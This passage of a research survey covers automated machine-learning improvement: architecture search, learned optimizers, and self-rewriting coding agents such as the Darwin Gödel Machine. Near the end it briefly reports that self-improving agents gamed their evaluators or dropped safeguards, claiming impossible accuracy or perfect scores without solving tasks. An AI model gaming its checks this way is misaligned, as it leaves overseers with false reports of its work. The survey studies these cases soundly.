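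The gain was clearer on Penn Treebank, a test of predicting the next word. The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. A score of 60 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 60 words. The new cell scored 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model.

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that Zoph and Le's search took two weeks on 800 processors, or about 270,000 processor hours. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and Shlens (2017) searched only for a cell on the CIFAR-10 image collection, then stacked copies of it into a larger network for the much bigger ImageNet collection. This network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28 per cent less computation.

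Most of the computation went into training each candidate from scratch, only to throw its weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this by building one large network that contains every candidate. Candidates that use the same function in the same place share its weights. Their method, ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights on designs from the controller and training the controller on how well those designs score. It then retrains the best design from scratch. ENAS took less than 16 hours on one graphics processor, reducing the computation more than a thousandfold. Its CIFAR-10 error was 2.89 per cent, compared with 2.65 per cent for the stacked-cell search.

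### Random designs from the same space

Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search and found that the controller did better. Later comparisons were often much less fair to random search. Pham and colleagues tried only one random design. The comparison for DARTS, a method that blends all the options and gradually learns how much weight to give each, used 8 random designs on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

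*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested two versions of random search with an adequate computing budget. The first trains many random designs briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. It evaluated more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank in the computing time DARTS had used. The second trains shared weights on random designs, uses those weights to score thousands more designs, and retrains the best one.

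| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, rerun by DARTS's developers | 58.6 | 2.91 (best run) |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 |

Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on text but did slightly worse on images. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search on text with different random seeds, however, it scored 56.5, a change larger than the gap between the two methods. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and none had released enough material for others to repeat the work exactly.

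Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even weaker baseline. They ran each method ten times and compared its average result with that of ten random designs, without selecting the best ones. On Penn Treebank the random designs averaged 60.1, ENAS 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and a method called NAO 62.0. These networks trained for less time than those in the table. On CIFAR-10 the same three methods beat random designs by less than 0.4 percentage points, and a fourth did worse than random.

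Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to weight sharing. They trained each of the 32 designs in the two-node space separately, ten times, to get a true ranking, then compared it with the ranking from shared weights. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement averaged −0.004. For image networks, it was 0.195 in the largest space they tried.

They then gave ENAS the true accuracies, taken from a published table of 423,624 image networks. The chance that its best design from ten runs would beat the best of ten random picks rose from 7 to 90 per cent. The controller could learn, but the evaluator's scores had been a poor guide to true accuracy. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a method that still searches with shared weights but re-ranks the leading candidates independently before training the winner in full.

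A better evaluator can't help much if all the designs are about equally good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. The designs' accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent and averaged 97.03, so picking the best would have gained about half a point over the average. Replacing the space's set of functions with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, while changes to the training recipe, such as longer training and more varied images, moved it by more than three. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the overall template and the recipe, which people had chosen before any search began. Similarly, the coding agents working on a travelling-salesman solver improved it no more than simple tuning did.

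The best reply came from a study of larger search spaces. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) searched for ImageNet networks that could run within a fixed time limit suited to phones. One search took about as much compute as training 20 random designs that met the limit.

| Designs in the space | Best of 20 random designs (% accuracy) | Search | Known good design |
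|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^21 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| About 10^28 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| About 10^43 | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

The lead over random designs grew from 0.9 to 2.5 points as the search space got larger, and even 250 random designs did not close it. So weight sharing can guide a search when researchers implement it carefully. But Bender and colleagues had built each space around designs that people or earlier searches had found, and the new search beat those designs by only 0.1 or 0.2 points (last column).

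### Primer and Lion

A less restricted search space contains more designs to discover, but makes good ones much harder to find. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for improvements to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. The system could rearrange basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78 per cent became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore started the evolutionary search from copies of the Transformer and tried about 25,000 variants, stopping the weak ones early.

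Two changes accounted for most of the gain. The first squares the output of ReLU, a step in the Transformer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second, in the attention step, mixes each position's information with that of the two positions before it. Both changes make each training step slower, but Primer needs so many fewer steps that training takes less computing overall. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched an established Transformer with 4.2 times less computing, and at 1.9 billion it needed a third as much computing as a comparable Transformer. So and colleagues measured these savings themselves, across three codebases with default settings. They dropped several of the search's other changes, including one that multiplied values by −1.12 to no effect.

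Lion came from a similar search over optimizers. In training, the gradient gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and the optimizer uses it to compute the update. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a short program and evolved it by inserting, deleting and changing single lines. For comparison, they tried two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. Evolution from AdamW also beat tuning AdamW's constants, even though the tuning used four times as much computing.

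After the researchers had simplified the winning program, what remained was Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and running average m, it computes

w ← w − η × [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the step size, and λ pulls weights gently towards zero. Suppose m is 0.2 and g is −1. Then 0.9m + 0.1g is 0.08, which is positive, so Lion lowers the weight by η (ignoring the pull), even though the latest gradient alone would raise it. A sum of 800 would give a step of the same size. Lion stores only one running average, so it needs less memory than AdamW.

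The gains depended heavily on the task. Chen and colleagues report that Lion needed up to five times less compute to train one set of image models and up to 2.3 times less for image generation. On language modelling its results were similar or better, and on some large language datasets the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. Lion also helped less with small batches.

Later work supports Lion's sign-based updates more than it supports Lion as a replacement for AdamW. The small evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, though it judged candidates on runs of 500 steps and kept some parts of Adam. At larger scale, researchers have turned to optimizers designed by people. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares two of these, SOAP and Muon, with AdamW on models with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of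 tokens. Both consistently outperformed AdamW, but the comparison did not include Lion.

### Optimizers that train themselves

Lion is a formula that somebody can read. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network, which takes in a weight's gradient and recent history and outputs the update. Training it takes two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains some other network, the target, for many steps.
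2. In the outer loop, a second optimizer adjusts the learned optimizer's own weights so that the next target will end up with a lower error.

The outer loop is also a training problem, so a learned optimizer can run it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), by Luke Metz and colleagues, used learned optimizers to train new ones. This is like a compiler that compiles itself, but the gains can continue after the first round because a better optimizer can find weights for the next optimizer that its predecessor would have missed.

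The controlling optimizer there was still trained by a hand-designed one. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, 2021) removed that dependence by starting with a population of learned optimizers with random weights and using them to train themselves. A third layer, population-based training, guided the choice of which optimizer ran the outer loop. Progress was slow at first, then accelerated rapidly as the optimizers got better at improving themselves.

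Metz calls this a positive feedback loop, and it fits the definition of compounding better than any case so far, because the optimizer being improved also does the improving. It is weaker evidence about later gains, because a random optimizer barely trains anything and so has enormous room to speed up. The speed-up could fade once the optimizer is as good as a good hand-made rule. The third layer and the tasks that defined a good optimizer also stayed as their designers wrote them.

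*VeLO* (2022) tested how much scale alone could improve learned optimizers. Its training used 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one chip. That is roughly 40 times the chip time of the Lion search, though the chips may differ. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, VeLO's developers claimed that it trained networks four times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size on half of their test tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14 per cent of them. The evaluation also notes that VeLO must be given the total number of training steps in advance, which is awkward for anyone who wants to stop early or train for longer.

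*Celo2* (2026) reports that the speed-ups did not carry over to language models with billions of parameters. Its learned optimizer, also called Celo2, beats VeLO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model after orders of magnitude less training than VeLO had, so most of VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months were probably unnecessary. Long training runs are another difficulty. *PyLO* (2025) tested a learned optimizer called μLO on image models over 150,000 steps and found that their training went off course early, probably because μLO had learned only from much shorter runs.

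*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) provides the most direct recent comparison between learned and hand-designed optimizers. The paper improves Celo2 by having it learn partly from a hand-designed "expert", Muon. After training on four tiny image tasks, the improved version still worked on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, where it did substantially better than Celo2 but worse than Muon. As long as the best learned optimizer performs worse than a hand-designed one, using it to train its successor would slow the loop down.

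### Language models as network designers

Researchers have also used language models to propose architectures. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system in which one set of agents writes designs and another criticises them. The system tests the designs that pass this review at increasing sizes, from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs at each size. Models usually failed when asked to write a whole design at once. Having them change one part at a time, as in genetic programming, raised the share of usable designs by about 86 percentage points.

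Genesys produced 1,162 designs, and the best ones beat architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks. With more than a thousand candidates, some would win several benchmarks by luck, and the models, at 350 million parameters, were tiny by current standards. The result is respectable for an automated designer, but Muon and SOAP have been through much harder tests.

ASI-Arch drew more attention, partly because of its paper's earlier title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which refers to the program that beat the world's best Go players. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) lists the paper under that title, but it is now called *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). A Researcher module proposes an architecture and writes its code, an Engineer and an Analyzer handle the later stages, and an Experience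 Repository stores lessons from earlier rounds.

The paper's boldest claim was that breakthroughs scale with computing power. A rising count of discoveries is weak evidence for that. Suppose one proposal in twenty beats a fixed baseline. A hundred trials will give about 5 "discoveries" and a thousand about 50, so the graph will be a straight line even if the system learns nothing. Random variation of a good design would also give a straight line, though perhaps a less steep one. If the improvements over the baseline are small, some of the 50 will also be lucky training runs.

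ASI-Arch would show compounding only if its earlier findings increased its success rate or the size of its gains. One could test this by running it twice on equal budgets, once with its repository and once with the repository emptied after every round. The developers call the system a closed loop, but the language model that proposes new architectures is not rebuilt using the ones it finds. Results feed back only through the repository, much as they do through SATLUTION's rulebase.

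### Held-out tests in place of certificates

A SAT solver can prove its answer, but nobody can write a short proof that a trained network will label photographs correctly, because no formula defines what counts as a cat. Researchers rely on held-out tests instead, which gradually become less reliable as a search keeps using them to choose between networks.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 designs that are all exactly 97.0 per cent accurate, and scores each on 5,000 images. Chance alone will spread the scores by about 0.24 points either way. If the designs make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will score about 97.8 per cent. This apparent gain of 0.8 points would be larger than most of the real differences Yang and colleagues measured, and it would vanish on new images. In practice, designs tend to fail on the same hard images, so the inflation is smaller.

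The standard protection is a second held-out set that plays no part in the search. Zoph and Le computed the test score only once, for the design that had done best on the first held-out set. It is easy to break this rule by accident. Li and Talwalkar describe scoring thousands of random designs on "the test set" in their CIFAR-10 experiment, although elsewhere they call it a separate held-out set. If they meant the final test images, their random search had a small unfair advantage. A field can gradually make the same mistake when hundreds of groups tune their methods on one benchmark and publish the versions that do well.

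The Lion search overfitted to small tasks, which fresh images of the same kind would not have prevented. Each candidate optimizer trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. During the search, Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested the current best program on a task about 500 times larger than the one guiding the search. In one run, results on the larger task began to decline after 15 per cent of the search, while the score on the smaller task kept rising. In another, the decline began only after 90 per cent, and the resulting program was better. The decline began early in half of 50 runs. The researchers then tested promising programs on a series of larger and larger tasks, which takes more computing but catches programs that work only on small ones.

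Some properties of a network do allow a proper check. A language model in training has to predict each word from the words before it, but a faulty design might let it read the next word directly, which would give it an excellent score and make it useless. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* warns that a single broken constraint can silently corrupt training in this field, and that the field's scores can be gamed. A simple program can check for reading ahead before training starts, by changing a later word and seeing whether any earlier prediction changes.

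## Agents that rewrite the program that improves them

A learned optimizer can train its successor, but it can't edit the code that runs the training. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine in 2003 to rewrite all of its own software, but nobody has built a practical version. Since 2023, researchers have instead built programs that use language models to rewrite their own code.

### The Gödel machine

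In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with a formula for its goal, such as the total reward it can expect to collect, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. Its initial proof searcher works through candidate programs and proofs until it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it would raise the expected reward. The machine then switches. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, notes that a switch may even destroy the proof searcher, if the proof shows that this is worthwhile.

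The proof also has to show that switching now is better than continuing to look for a different change. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a small gain that rules out a larger one. But if the axioms misdescribe the machine's surroundings, a valid proof can justify a harmful change, just as a correct Lean proof can establish the wrong statement.

The main obstacle is that useful changes can rarely be proved useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. A tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the new tool helps would need axioms covering the behaviour of a network with billions of weights and the tasks people will give the agent. A Gödel machine that never found a proof would keep running its original code.

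*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that the original design had no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents appeared. Those agents, however, use tests instead of requiring proof, which was the point of the design. Tests are much easier to get than proofs but less certain. On a test of 60 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks will usually score between 37 and 63 per cent, so a change that does nothing can easily look like an improvement.

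### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to improve the program that calls the model. It began with a short program, the seed improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts the model for several better versions of the code, and returns the one with the highest score. The seed improver is itself code, so it can be its own input.

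Each improver is tested by having it improve a simple algorithm for a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each puzzle has strings of ten bits and a secret set of positions. A string's label depends on whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. The algorithm gets 100 labelled strings, some with wrong labels, and must predict the labels of 20 more. An improver's score is the average accuracy of the algorithms it produces.

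One round of self-improvement works like this:

1. The current improver takes its own source code as the code to improve.
2. It asks the language model for new versions.
3. Each new version tries to improve the simple parity algorithm, and the accuracy of the result becomes its score.
4. The best version becomes the improver for the next round.

With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61 per cent. The average over five runs, measured on puzzles not used in the search, rose during the first three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the seed improver started at 65 per cent, but the average then fell, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. Mixtral, an open model, also got worse, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless.

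GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its changes replaced random text in a program, which might leave a short parity algorithm working but break the longer improver. If the damaged improver then returned its input unchanged, progress stopped.

Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five new tasks without further changes:

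| Task | Seed improver (%) | After four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maximum cut (splitting a network in two) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| String puzzle | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |

These are held-out tests, and the gains on the first three tasks are large. However, the improved version sampled solutions from the model at three levels of randomness, so some of its lead may come from making more attempts. The 3-SAT formulas had only 50 variables, far fewer than formulas in the SAT Competition have.

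GPT-4 mostly added known search heuristics to the improver for its own use, including versions of genetic algorithms, bandits and beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and expands each of them. After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best solutions and adjusted how often it tried bolder changes based on what had worked. Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver that writes better parity algorithms is not necessarily better at improving itself.

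### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces that problem by using coding tasks as the test, since editing its own code is also a coding task. It starts with one simple agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool that runs commands, and a tool that displays or overwrites whole files. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. In a second benchmark, Polyglot, the model o3-mini solved programming exercises in six languages.

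On SWE-bench, each of the 80 rounds had these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
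5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solved 40 per cent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. This formula is itself a search heuristic, and the agents could not change it.

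Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts. The Polyglot scores are for a subset of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |

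The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change made every later change harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

In the version where the starting agent makes every change, the improver never gets better, so comparing this version with the full system is close to a test of compounding. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so about a third of the gain depended on agents improving themselves. The improved agents also broke new agents less often. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made the changes.

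The budgets were unequal, though. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. The fixed improver could have run for more rounds with the extra $12,000 or so, although its gains had already tapered off.

The headline scores are probably somewhat too high as well. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the Polyglot subset used in the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2 per cent on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The SWE-bench score of 50.0 per cent comes from 200 tasks that had also guided the search. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks.

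Many of the changes resembled ones a programmer might make. The system modified its editing tool to show selected lines and replace a single passage. It also made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. Extra attempts cost money, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents were more expensive to run, so part of the gain came from spending more on each task.

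The improvements carried over to other models very unevenly:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

Zhang and colleagues treat all four results as evidence that the improvements generalise. The SWE-bench results support this, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot is very weak evidence. The Polyglot search may mostly have found workarounds for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not share. In a test across benchmarks, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, solving 24.5 per cent compared with the starting agent's 20.0 per cent.

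### Choosing which agent to build on

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by measuring the correlation between the score used to pick a parent and the best score its descendants later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

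The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, while its two children solved 2 and 4. The family solved 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Agent B solved only 4 of 10, but its children solved 6 and 8, which gives the family 60 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The pooled scores correlated much better with later success, at 0.78 and 0.63, but each system's figures come from its own search and so cover different agents.

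Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of this measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that every test is repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. It does not cover the pooled score, which is only an estimate.

In a direct comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agent, used the same models and had 800 task attempts for testing. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40.0 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent 53.3 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7 per cent, a difference of only two tasks between the last two. The saving in computing was much clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Some of that saving came from keeping all the processors busy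 rather than from choosing better parent agents.

Wang and colleagues ran a longer search with 8,000 task attempts, then tested the resulting agent, which used GPT-5 mini, on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for its starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent run with the same model. The lead over SWE-agent is a single task, which suggests that the search matched human designers.

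### Rewriting the step that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposed changes using instructions that people had written specifically for coding. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit in *Hyperagents* by letting the system also edit the part that proposes changes. The system's first instruction was only to modify any part of the code.

The hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and much better on other kinds of task. On one of these, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, their median accuracy over five runs was 71 per cent after 100 rounds, compared with zero for the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine. They roughly matched a version of the older system whose instructions people had rewritten for the new tasks. That version reached 59 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

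The starting agent also scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format. Part of the rise to 71 per cent came from fixing the format.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took improvers that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a better grader of answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to it. They froze each improver's own code so that it could not improve itself during the test.

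| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 |
| Only the part that proposes changes | 62 |
| Both parts | 63 |

This is very close to the test of compounding set out at the start, since an improved improver and the original began with the same grader and ran for the same number of rounds. The improved one did much better, but the size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader also scored zero because of bad formatting, so an improver that fixed the format would have had a large advantage.

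The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent and those without it reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier gains gave the system a head start, but the experiment does not show that they raised its final performance.

The additions that the evolved improvers carried with them included a record of scores over time and a written memory. According to one entry in the memory, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. SATLUTION's self-written rules served a similar purpose.

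### What stayed fixed

All four systems could rewrite the code around a language model, but none could change the model's weights:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code, including how it picks the best candidate | Language model, scoring function |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working | Language models, benchmarks, choice of parents, instructions for proposing changes |
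| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working | Language models, benchmarks, rules for choosing and testing agents |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | Language models, evaluator, tasks, number of rounds, choice of parents |

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents modify how parents are chosen. They kept parent selection fixed in the main experiments to make runs comparable, and kept the evaluator fixed partly to prevent gaming.

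The fixed model limits how much this rewriting can achieve. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's held-out test, evolution over 8,000 task attempts added 5.3 points, and replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 then added another 8.7. The benefit of a better model also depends on the code around it. On SWE-bench, moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 did not improve the Darwin Gödel Machine's crude starting agent but raised its evolved agent's score from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent.

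In some runs, the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed their evaluators or dropped safeguards, much as Eurisko's H59 had inflated its own score. With the Self-Taught Optimizer, Zelikman and colleagues noticed an impossible accuracy of over 1,000 per cent and searched the generated code for missing safeguards. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found that an agent with a perfect score had not solved the underlying problem.

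## How large the gains are and whether they compound

Each row of this table gives one system's main gain and the rival or starting point it had to beat.

| System | Gain | Compared with | Rounds | Shape of the gains | What fed back into the improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, mathematics | 11 valuable new heuristics | No comparison | About 500 hours | Not recorded | The heuristics themselves |
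| ENIGMA | 70% more theorems proved | One tuned strategy | 4, then deeper trees | Shrank every round | New proofs, as training data |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% of problems solved, against 80.7% | Kimina-Prover, equal attempts | Not reported | Not reported | Checked proofs |
| SATLUTION | 4% more formulas solved | AE-Kissat-MAB | 70 | Fastest in the first 5 to 10 rounds | Written rules |
| Magellan, speed | 0.6% faster Clang | LLVM's hand-written rule | 60, then a second search | No lead until the second search | Nothing |
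| AlphaEvolve, Gemini | 1% less training time | Engineers' own heuristic | One change put into use | A single step | A slightly cheaper next model |
| Architecture search for phones | 0.1 to 0.2 points more accurate | Known good designs | One search per space | A single result | Scores of earlier designs |
| Self-trained optimizers | Learned to train networks | Random weights | Continuous | Slow, then accelerating | The optimizer itself |
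| Darwin Gödel Machine | 30 points more tasks solved | Its own starting agent | 80 | Uneven | The agent's own code |

The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked by size, but the choice of baseline explains much of the spread. Gains over well-tuned baselines are mostly in single digits. The large gains were measured against a single strategy or the system's own starting point. ENIGMA's 70 per cent gain fell to between 2 and 6 per cent when the baseline could use a portfolio of strategies, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain only brought it roughly level with a leading human-designed agent.

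How quickly the gains appear to shrink also depends on the unit. ENIGMA added 5,433 theorems in its first round, 628 in its third and 286 in its fourth. The final version proved another 710 when given six times as long per problem. If each doubling of the time limit adds about the same number of theorems, the fourth round's gain was equivalent to roughly doubling the time limit, and the third round's to increasing it nearly fivefold. The gains still shrank, but less than the raw counts suggest. Telling whether gains compound requires a measure like this of how much computing a better heuristic saves, and few of the groups report one.

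### Coding agents as algorithm designers

Lv and colleagues tested how far general coding agents can get against good human-written solvers. They used the travelling salesman problem and four others:

- **Flow-shop scheduling:** choose one order in which jobs pass through a line of machines, so that the last job finishes as early as possible.
- **Glass cutting:** cut an order of pieces from flawed sheets with little waste.
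- **Grid maintenance:** schedule repairs to a power network while keeping risk low.
- **Truck loading:** pack car parts into trucks at the lowest cost of transport and storage.

Saint-Gobain, the French grid operator RTE and Renault had set the last three for an international optimization contest.

In flow-shop scheduling, the order of the jobs affects how long the work takes. Suppose job A needs one hour on the first machine and then three on the second, while job B needs three and then one. Both jobs are done after five hours if A goes first, but after seven if B does, because the second machine stands idle for the first three hours. With 800 jobs, there are far too many orders to try them all.

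The agents were Codex with GPT-6-Astra, Kimi-code with KIMI-K3, Zcode with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers used Codex only to improve the flow-shop and travelling-salesman solvers. In one task, an agent received a human-written solver and could change any part of it. In the other, it had to write a solver from the problem description, though it could still use algorithms its model had learned in training. On the contest problems, each agent could run 50 full evaluations on a development set. The researchers then froze its program and ran it on held-out problems. For flow-shop scheduling and the travelling salesman problem, the held-out problems were also larger.

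| Held-out measure (lower is better) | Human solver | Best improved version | Best from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, % above best known | 2.05 | 0.45 | −0.46 |
| Travelling salesman, % above best known | 2.24 as supplied, 0.0143 with one setting changed | 0.0144 | 0.40 |
| Glass cutting, % wasted | 5.34 | 5.19 | 18.7 |
| Grid maintenance, risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 | 16,696 |
| Truck loading, % above contest best | 0.42 | −0.29 | 21.7 |

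The last two rows cover only problems on which every compared solver gave valid answers in all its runs. These were 6 of the 15 grid maintenance problems and 83 of the 105 truck loading problems.

The agents improved the supplied solvers for all five problems, including a solver derived from the winner of the glass-cutting contest. Without a solver to start from, they did very well on flow-shop scheduling but far worse than the experts on glass cutting and truck loading. Their truck-loading programs obeyed every loading rule in all 315 runs, compared with 271 for the human solver, but the solutions they found were worse.

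On flow-shop scheduling, the agents that started from scratch beat those that started from the human solver. That solver belonged to a family of algorithms published in 2007, and may have kept the agents close to an outdated design. An earlier gain can therefore hinder a later search as well as help it.

The travelling-salesman result depends heavily on the baseline. The supplied solver, EAX, keeps a population of tours and combines them. Compared with the supplied version, the agents cut the excess tour length by 97 to 99 per cent. But when Lv and colleagues changed only EAX's population, from 300 tours to 100, it did slightly better than the best agent's version. All four agents had beaten this smaller population on the smaller development problems, but that advantage did not carry over to the held-out problems. Codex scored best on the development problems and worst on the held-out ones,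 where the two largest maps accounted for 79 per cent of its total excess. None of the four agents changed EAX's central method of combining tours.

Lv and colleagues also compared the agents with fixed procedures that used the same DeepSeek model. ReEvo, which could rewrite only one designated function, cut the flow-shop excess from 2.05 to 1.94 per cent. OpenEvolve, which could rewrite the whole program, cut it to 0.91 per cent, compared with 1.08 per cent for the DeepSeek agent. The agent did better on the travelling salesman problem, and on glass cutting OpenEvolve still returned the original solver after 50 evaluations. Each agent had only one attempt at each solver, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

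These loops were open, but they show that returns diminish as the starting solver gets stronger. The agents removed more than three quarters of the excess left by a mediocre flow-shop solver, but only 3 per cent of the waste left by a champion glass-cutting solver, and they did not improve on a well-configured EAX.

### When improvement accelerates

Economists have a standard equation for progress that feeds on research and gets harder as it goes. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity:

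(1/S) × dS/dt = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

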